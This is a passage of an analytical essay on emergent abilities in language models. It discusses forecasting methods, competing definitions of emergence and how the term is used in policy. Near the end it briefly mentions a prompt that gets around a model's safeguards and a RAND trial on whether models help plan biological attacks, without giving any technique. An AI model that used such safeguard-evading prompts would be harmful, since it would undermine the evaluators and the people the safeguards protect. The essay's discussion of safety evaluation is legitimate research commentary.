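2. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options add up to 1, about 40% passed.
3. For the Brier score, the share was almost the same as in the second step.
4. For accuracy, it was lower still.

The second step reduces predictability the most because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2%, and the probability of the only wrong option from 0.5% to 3%. The loss on the correct answer improves, but the correct answer's share of the two options' combined probability falls from 67% to 40%, and the model now chooses wrongly. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option too.

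This complicates the 2023 argument, which had the same lead author. A curve may look smooth under the Brier score, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues conclude that continuous measures of this kind are not enough to restore predictability. Their evidence is a set of correlations for single questions. The average over a whole benchmark may be easier to predict, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often a forecast would fail.

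### Forecasting from finetuned small models

Snell and colleagues attempted the forecast that the 2022 inference seems to rule out. Given only models that score near chance on a task, they tried to predict the training loss at which larger models would start to succeed with few-shot prompts. They describe the score, as a function of training loss, by a line that is flat and then rises:

- score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

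where B is the floor, A the slope of the rise and E the loss at which it starts. Their method uses the fact that finetuning on a task moves E towards weaker models, and that more finetuning examples move it further:

1. Take copies of one small model saved at different points in its training.
2. Finetune each copy on the task with various numbers of examples, D, and record the scores.
3. Fit a formula for how E moves with the number of examples, E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.
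4. Extend the formula down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The resulting E is the forecast.

They fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from the OpenLLaMA family and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the actual value. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

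To find out how early the method works, they removed the copies with the most training and repeated the forecast. The first model to show the ability used 4.3 times as much compute as the earliest successful forecast on MMLU, 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

The tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly loose at large scales. For Meta's LLaMA 2 family, Snell and colleagues equate 0.15 nats with an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold change in size, which is about as far ahead as the method predicts. It corresponds to a smaller change among the smaller models in the main experiment, because their loss falls faster as they grow. Most of the errors were also well below the limit.

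For other reasons too, the results look slightly better than a true forecast would. Snell and colleagues compared two formulas for E(D) on the same four tasks and found that the one above generally predicted best, so it might fit a fifth task less well. On GSM8K, three of the 3-billion-parameter copies had technically passed the emergence point. Few evaluators would have noticed, because the copies scored below 3%, and always giving the most common answer from the training questions scores 2.6%. The GSM8K forecasts also failed at one intermediate amount of compute, probably because of noise, but succeeded on either side of it.

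The only forecast about models that did not yet exist was for APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. LLaMA 2 solved 0.04% of them at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, if Meta continued to scale the family on the same data. They say they cannot check the prediction.

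The 2022 inference is therefore too strong if it means that no measurement of models at chance can predict the scale at which larger models will succeed. But the evidence covers only four well-studied tasks, and the predictions extend only to models trained with two to four times as much compute. Snell and colleagues point out that this range falls far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for tasks on which small models already succeed. Their method also predicts where the score starts to rise but not how high it will go. It relies on finetuning, whereas Wei had asked for a smooth substitute measure, so his version of the challenge remained open.

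### Forecasting accuracy directly

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closer to the procedure Wei described. It introduces a neural network that predicts a language model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The reasoning is that an average loss hides useful information, and that no single formula fits every task, since some improve steadily, some level off and some get worse with scale. Across 66 tasks, the predictions had a mean absolute error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped (logistic) curves. The network also worked on model families and tasks outside its training data.

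An average error of 2 points does not show that a method can predict a rise from chance, because missing by 1 point on 60 tasks and by 12 points on the other 6 gives the same average. Testing Wei's challenge would require measuring the error separately on tasks where every model available at the time of the forecast was at chance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled experiments, but that emergent abilities, noisy measures and differences in how developers train their models frequently break these laws.

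Some of the unpredictability may come from chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* examines models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On multiple-choice questions, grammar tests and inputs longer than those in training, performance improved smoothly with scale for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others, even under continuous measures of loss. Near the threshold, models of the same size tended to fall into two groups, those with the ability and those without it, and the share with the ability grew gradually with scale.

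Suppose that successful models score 90% on a four-option test and the rest score 25%. If 10% of seeds succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the third, the average scores are 31.5%, 57.5% and 83.5%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size could easily get 25%, 25% and 90%, which meets the chance criterion and looks sharp. Another laboratory using the same recipe could get 25%, 90% and 90%, and would report emergence at a smaller scale.

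If this happens in large models too, the best possible forecast for a single new model is a probability of success. Snell and colleagues give a range for each emergence point. For the four benchmark tasks, they calculate it from checkpoints from one training run. For APPS, they use three LLaMA 2 models, each a different size. Neither calculation compares models of the same size trained with different seeds.

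## What a positive result says about emergence in the wider sense

Scientists used the word "emergence" long before they applied it to language models, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably interpret it in many ways. A task that meets the chance criterion is emergent by the 2022 definition, but it may not be emergent in other senses, most of which do not compare small models with large ones.

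### From "More Is Different" to the 2022 definition

Berti and colleagues quote a passage from "More Is Different", Philip Anderson's 1972 essay on how the sciences relate to one another. Anderson argues there that physicists cannot understand large collections of particles by extrapolating from a few, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Chemistry therefore needs its own laws in addition to those of physics, and biology needs its own in addition to those of chemistry. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie gives examples of such properties. A single gold atom is not shiny, but a large enough grain is, and niobium is a superconductor only in bulk.

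Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to machine learning in a 2022 blog post. He used "emergence" for qualitative changes that result from quantitative increases in scale, and "phase transition" for the sharp ones. His examples include uranium, which abruptly starts a chain reaction once there is enough of it, and work, which gradually becomes more specialised as communities grow. He also gives examples from computing, including the price of storage. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars, and cheaper storage made it practical for computers to learn from large collections of text. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dated from 1949.

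Wei and colleagues adapt their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt's, but they call the rise in the scaling curve a phase transition, merging "emergence" and "phase transition", which he had kept separate. An ability that grew steadily from nothing to mastery could be emergent under Steinhardt's definition but is not under theirs.

In an explainer, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the one-sentence definition from Wei and colleagues includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability. Read literally, it would cover the abilities of professional basketball players, who lacked them at age five and acquired them through many small improvements. Yet Wei and colleagues say that small improvements can be mistaken for emergence when a coarse measure hides them as they add up.

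The comparison also changed when the concept of emergence moved from physics to language models. Anderson's kind of comparison is between a whole and its parts, such as a grain of gold and its atoms. A scaling curve instead compares separate wholes. OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 separately, and the larger model does not contain the smaller one.

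Wei and colleagues say that the abilities they define are only one of several types of emergence in the field. They also describe an "emergent sociological shift", in which researchers moved from specialised models to general-purpose ones. They include in this shift results like GPT-3's record on TriviaQA, where it beat models built specially for such tasks. The chance criterion cannot test for a change in how researchers work.

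### Abilities that nobody trained for

People also call an ability emergent when it develops without anyone aiming for it. Berti and colleagues report that the word often covers everything a model picks up implicitly while it learns to predict text. Rishi Bommasani, who also co-wrote the 2022 survey, used it in a similar way with colleagues in 2021. In a phrase that Rogers and Luccioni quote, they described GPT-3's few-shot performance as an emergent property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". CSET lists the same 2021 work among the early uses of "emergence" for unexpected jumps, so readers have taken the same text in two different senses.

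The chance criterion does not test whether a model was trained specifically for an ability. GPT-3 learned to answer trivia questions by predicting text, with no special training on TriviaQA, but its accuracy rises smoothly with scale, so the ability fails the criterion. The survey lists eight-digit addition with written-out intermediate results as emergent, even though researchers had finetuned the LaMDA models for exactly that procedure.

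Wei and colleagues discuss emergence in this wider sense when they write that few-shot tasks are also unpredictable because pre-training does not explicitly include them. Test scores cannot confirm this, because it is a claim about the training text.

Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models. The first is the 2022 definition, and the second is a version of it that stresses sharpness and unpredictability. The third covers properties that the developers did not explicitly train the model for. The fourth is almost the opposite and covers properties that the model learned from its pre-training data. Rogers and Luccioni suggest calling these "learned properties".

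They then distinguish two readings of "not explicitly trained for". On one, a property is emergent if the developers did not know they were training the model for it. They object that, on this reading, training is a very expensive way of finding out what is on the web. ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves, many of them illegal, but this is unsurprising because the web has so many records of chess games.

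On the other reading, a property is emergent only if the model never saw training data for it, so a claim of emergence requires showing that nothing in the training text could have taught it. Outsiders cannot show this when a company keeps its data secret, and Rogers and Luccioni argue that researchers lack a method for showing it even with open data. Writing new test questions is not enough, because a new question may closely resemble one in the training text. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training questions. Rogers and Luccioni conclude that there is no evidence of emergence in this sense.

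GPT-3's three-digit addition shows how much this reading and the chance criterion can differ. Brown and colleagues found 17 of their 2,000 test problems in the training data. The problems were a random sample from a million possible pairs of numbers, so the data probably contained roughly 8,500 such sums. The scores still meet the chance criterion, even though the model had certainly seen examples of three-digit addition in training.

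Rogers and Luccioni also use the training data to criticise the 2022 definition. If small and large models all learned from text that resembles the test, the large ones would do better simply because they have more capacity to learn. An ability that is absent in small models and present in large ones would then be an ordinary learned property. Wei and colleagues could accept this, because they define emergence without reference to where an ability comes from. They also suggest that more parameters allow better memorisation, which would help with questions about the world. But the criticism counts against anyone who takes a positive result as a sign that the model went beyond its data.

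### A simpler description of the network

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take their sense of emergence from the study of complex systems. For them, a system shows emergence when it has organised itself so that a shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. Their example is a fluid, whose flow can be predicted from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Krakauer and colleagues call these quantities coarse-grained, and they state that emergence requires no abrupt change.

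They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new internal organisation, which a simpler description fits.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
- **Compression:** the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
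- **Novel bases:** the system develops an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** what the system learned on one task helps it with different ones.

The chance criterion comes closest to the condition on criticality, but it covers only half of it. A scaling curve can show that scores rose quickly, but not that a new description now fits the network's internals.

Suppose that two networks both add three-digit numbers perfectly. One has stored the answers to all million possible pairs. The other has stored only 200 results, the sum of each of the 100 pairs of digits with and without a carry, and works through the columns from right to left. They get the same score on a test of three-digit sums, but only the second has a short description, "it adds column by column", that predicts what it will do, perhaps even with longer numbers.

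Krakauer and colleagues think that behaviour is especially weak evidence of emergence in language models, because training adjusts each parameter to fit an enormous amount of human writing. An impressive ability may therefore largely reflect what went in. They call such systems "knowledge-in" and contrast them with "knowledge-out" systems, where complex behaviour comes out of simple components. In a quartz crystal, for example, simple atoms bond under pressure and the crystal can then turn mechanical stress into electricity, a property that nobody designed. Emergence is still possible in a knowledge-in system, but they hold that establishing it requires looking inside the network.

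They also argue that a sudden jump in performance isn't enough to show emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds its last control loop, and then work perfectly, but only because the program is now complete. They don't accept the comparison with phase transitions as it stands, either. In physics the quantity that changes is usually a single number, such as temperature, whereas "scale" means a great many interdependent parameters, a great deal of text, or both.

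Krakauer and colleagues' criterion for emergence can also apply where there is no scaling curve. A network trained only on sequences of legal Othello moves formed an internal representation of the board, which they treat as a possible case of emergence through compression. They remain cautious because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose legal moves.

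Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and ask whether a simple circuit inside the network tracks an ability, whether changing that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit makes the individual weights irrelevant to predicting it. They write that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense. They report that researchers have begun to answer the three questions for only a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list remain untested, so a positive result under the chance criterion usually doesn't settle whether an ability is emergent in Anderson's sense.

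### The whole against its parts

McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, meaning that a property of a system is emergent if the system's individual parts do not have it. The shininess of a piece of gold is emergent, but its mass is not, because the mass is the sum of the masses of its atoms. McKenzie discusses twelve other characteristics that people associate with emergence, including discontinuity and unpredictability, but leaves them out of the definition because some may be neither necessary nor sufficient for novelty.

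McKenzie separates discontinuity from novelty because either can occur without the other. Water's density drops suddenly when it boils, but he sees no qualitative difference between the liquid and the gas, since one can be turned into the other by changing the temperature and pressure along a path where every property changes smoothly. Glasses, by contrast, acquire new properties gradually as they cool. If language models are like other systems in this respect, a sharp rise in a score neither guarantees novelty nor is required for it.

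In the wider sense, an ability is emergent if the whole system has it but its parts do not, and it is hard to find an ability of a language model that does not qualify. An artificial neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal, so no single neuron can answer a trivia question. CSET makes the same point about deep learning in general, where people design the network's structure and training procedure but not the abilities that result. Rogers and Luccioni agree that emergence in the philosophers' sense fits language models, but add that it also fits most other deep learning models, including a simple network that sorts texts into positive and negative, so it does not make the latest language models special. The chance criterion does not help here, because no score could show that an ability was not emergent in this sense.

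McKenzie also mentions an alternative closer to the chance criterion, which compares the whole with a random configuration of the same system instead of with its parts. He connects this with the finding that some models score close to random guessing until they reach a critical size. But a model can score at chance on a task without being randomly configured. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scores 26.0% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, but 58% on TriviaQA, so its parameters are far from random. Applying McKenzie's comparison to a language model would mean testing the network before and after training. GPT-3's smooth improvement on TriviaQA would probably count as emergent on that test too.

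### A world with only large models

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík objects to the 2022 definition on different grounds. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he calls it "too phenomenological", meaning that it describes how an ability appears on a graph and leaves out the mechanisms inside the network. He thinks this gives the false impression that only abilities that improve suddenly and unpredictably are emergent.

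Steinhardt also doubts that scale deserves its central place. A substance needs a huge number of particles to undergo a phase transition, but a parameter such as temperature triggers the transition. His example from machine learning is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples long before it can solve new ones. In the experiments he describes, networks solved all their training problems after about 1,000 steps but almost no new ones. After a million steps, they solved nearly all the new ones. The networks stayed the same size, so the improvement could not appear on a plot against parameter count, though it could appear on a plot against training compute, because longer runs use more compute.

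Havlík then supposes that people had only ever used models large enough to acquire all their abilities easily. Nobody would know how small models perform, so nobody could define emergent abilities by scale. The abilities would still have arisen and would still have causes. He infers that the difference between small and large models cannot be what makes an ability emergent.

The 2022 definition and the chance criterion give opposite results in this imagined world. If there are no smaller models, "not present in smaller models" is trivially true of every ability. The chance criterion needs at least one model that scores near chance, so no ability could meet it. Similarly, the three emergent BIG-Bench tasks on which even the smallest PaLM model succeeded would not have counted as emergent if judged by the PaLM family alone.

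A defender can reply that people in Havlík's world have not done the experiment, and that they could train small models to find out which abilities are missing. This is a good reply if the definition is meant to sort abilities by how they depend on scale. It does not help anyone who treats the definition as an account of what emergence is, because an ability should not become emergent when a laboratory trains a smaller model.

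Havlík argues that nobody can deduce a network's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, and suggests that the only way to find out may be to train the network and see. He concludes that the abilities must be emergent. This may well be true, but it applies equally to TriviaQA and MMLU, so it cannot explain why their curves look so different.

He also responds to Rogers and Luccioni's list of definitions, arguing that they are compatible because each describes one aspect of the same underlying process. But these aspects do not always occur together. GPT-3's skill at trivia arose without special training but improved smoothly with scale. LaMDA's ability to add numbers by writing out the steps appeared only above a certain model size, but it came from special training. Even if a single process underlies all the aspects, finding one does not establish the others.

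### The case for a narrow definition

The best defence of Wei and colleagues is that they set out to do less than their critics ask. They offer a "focused definition" and do not claim it captures everything people mean by emergence. A narrow definition also has practical advantages.

One advantage of the definition is that it needs only scores. Hendrycks and colleagues could use GPT-3 only through a paid interface, so they could not have looked for the internal mechanism that Krakauer and colleagues require, but they could plot a scaling curve. The definition can also rule abilities out. Under it, 67 of the 210 BIG-Bench tasks count as emergent, whereas a definition based on novelty would have accepted every task that any model could do.

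A positive result also shows researchers where an explanation is needed. Wei and colleagues say there are few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge as they do. They suggest, for example, that a task requiring a certain number of sequential reasoning steps might need a network with at least about that many layers. They also propose building an artificial task out of several smaller ones and measuring how each part improves with scale. Investigating a positive result can help explain it, as when researchers traced the flat stretch in OLMo's MMLU scores partly to the separate skill of answering with a letter.

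This defence covers the narrow definition but not everything in the 2022 survey. By citing Anderson and calling the rise a phase transition, Wei and colleagues invite readers to assume that something has changed inside the model. It is also unclear how well the criterion detects such changes. It would miss a new internal mechanism that improved scores gradually from the start, and researchers have so far examined too few tasks to say whether those with a flat stretch in scores are more likely than others to involve a new mechanism.

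A positive result supports a claim about measured performance. For three-digit addition, the claim is that GPT-3's exact-match scores with 50 worked examples stay close to the level expected from guessing up to 6.7 billion parameters and are far above it at 175 billion. The threshold is specific to these models, this prompt and this baseline. The table applies the other senses of emergence to the same case.

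| Sense of "emergent" | What would establish it | Three-digit addition in GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it (Wei and colleagues) | Scores from models of several sizes | Yes, at 13 or 175 billion parameters, depending on the margin |
| No training data for the ability (one reading in Rogers and Luccioni) | A search of the training text | No, because the text included such sums |
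| A new, simpler description of the network (Krakauer and colleagues) | Study of the network's internal workings | The scores cannot show it |
| Novel compared with the parts (*Emergence*) | Showing that single components lack the ability | Yes, as for practically any ability |

### How the word reaches policy readers

The distinctions in the table tend to disappear when people use the term outside the research literature. One of CSET's two examples is a voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, which said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody expected them to have. CSET notes that no scientific definition of emergence ever included the claim that models teach themselves. The voiceover combined the idea of an ability that nobody trained for with a suggestion that the model had set out to learn it.

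The House Science Committee made the opposite mistake. It wrote that the 2022 survey had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the inference from the survey's exact-match scores to a sudden change in the model, not the scores themselves. If a committee takes "emergent" to mean all of these things at once, evidence against one can look like evidence against the rest.

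CSET's explainer is much more careful, but its summary still defines emergent capabilities as those that appear "suddenly and unpredictably" as models grow. This fairly describes how researchers use the term, and CSET later notes that the 2022 definition contains neither word. A reader who stops at the summary may assume that every ability on the 2022 list has been shown to appear both suddenly and unpredictably.

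The difference matters for how people judge risk. CSET explains that the topic attracts attention because dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting serious software flaws, might appear without warning. Wei and colleagues write that such risks are important whether or not they count as "emergent" under their definition. A negative result should not be much comfort, because an ability that improved smoothly from the smallest model upwards would fail the chance criterion and could still become dangerous.

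The criterion is also hard to apply to the abilities that policymakers care about most. CSET describes a RAND Corporation trial in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, to see whether the model helped. Developing and running the trial took almost a year after the release of GPT-4. Plotting a scaling curve would require repeating the trial with a series of models, and the performance of the teams without a model would have to serve as the chance level.

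Even a complete curve of performance against scale would give its weakest evidence about smaller models, where a regulator might look for reassurance, because no evaluator can try every prompt. CSET gives the example of a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, which human testers may miss and an automated search may then find. A regulator who exempted models below the emergent scale from testing would be relying on evaluators having tried the right prompts.
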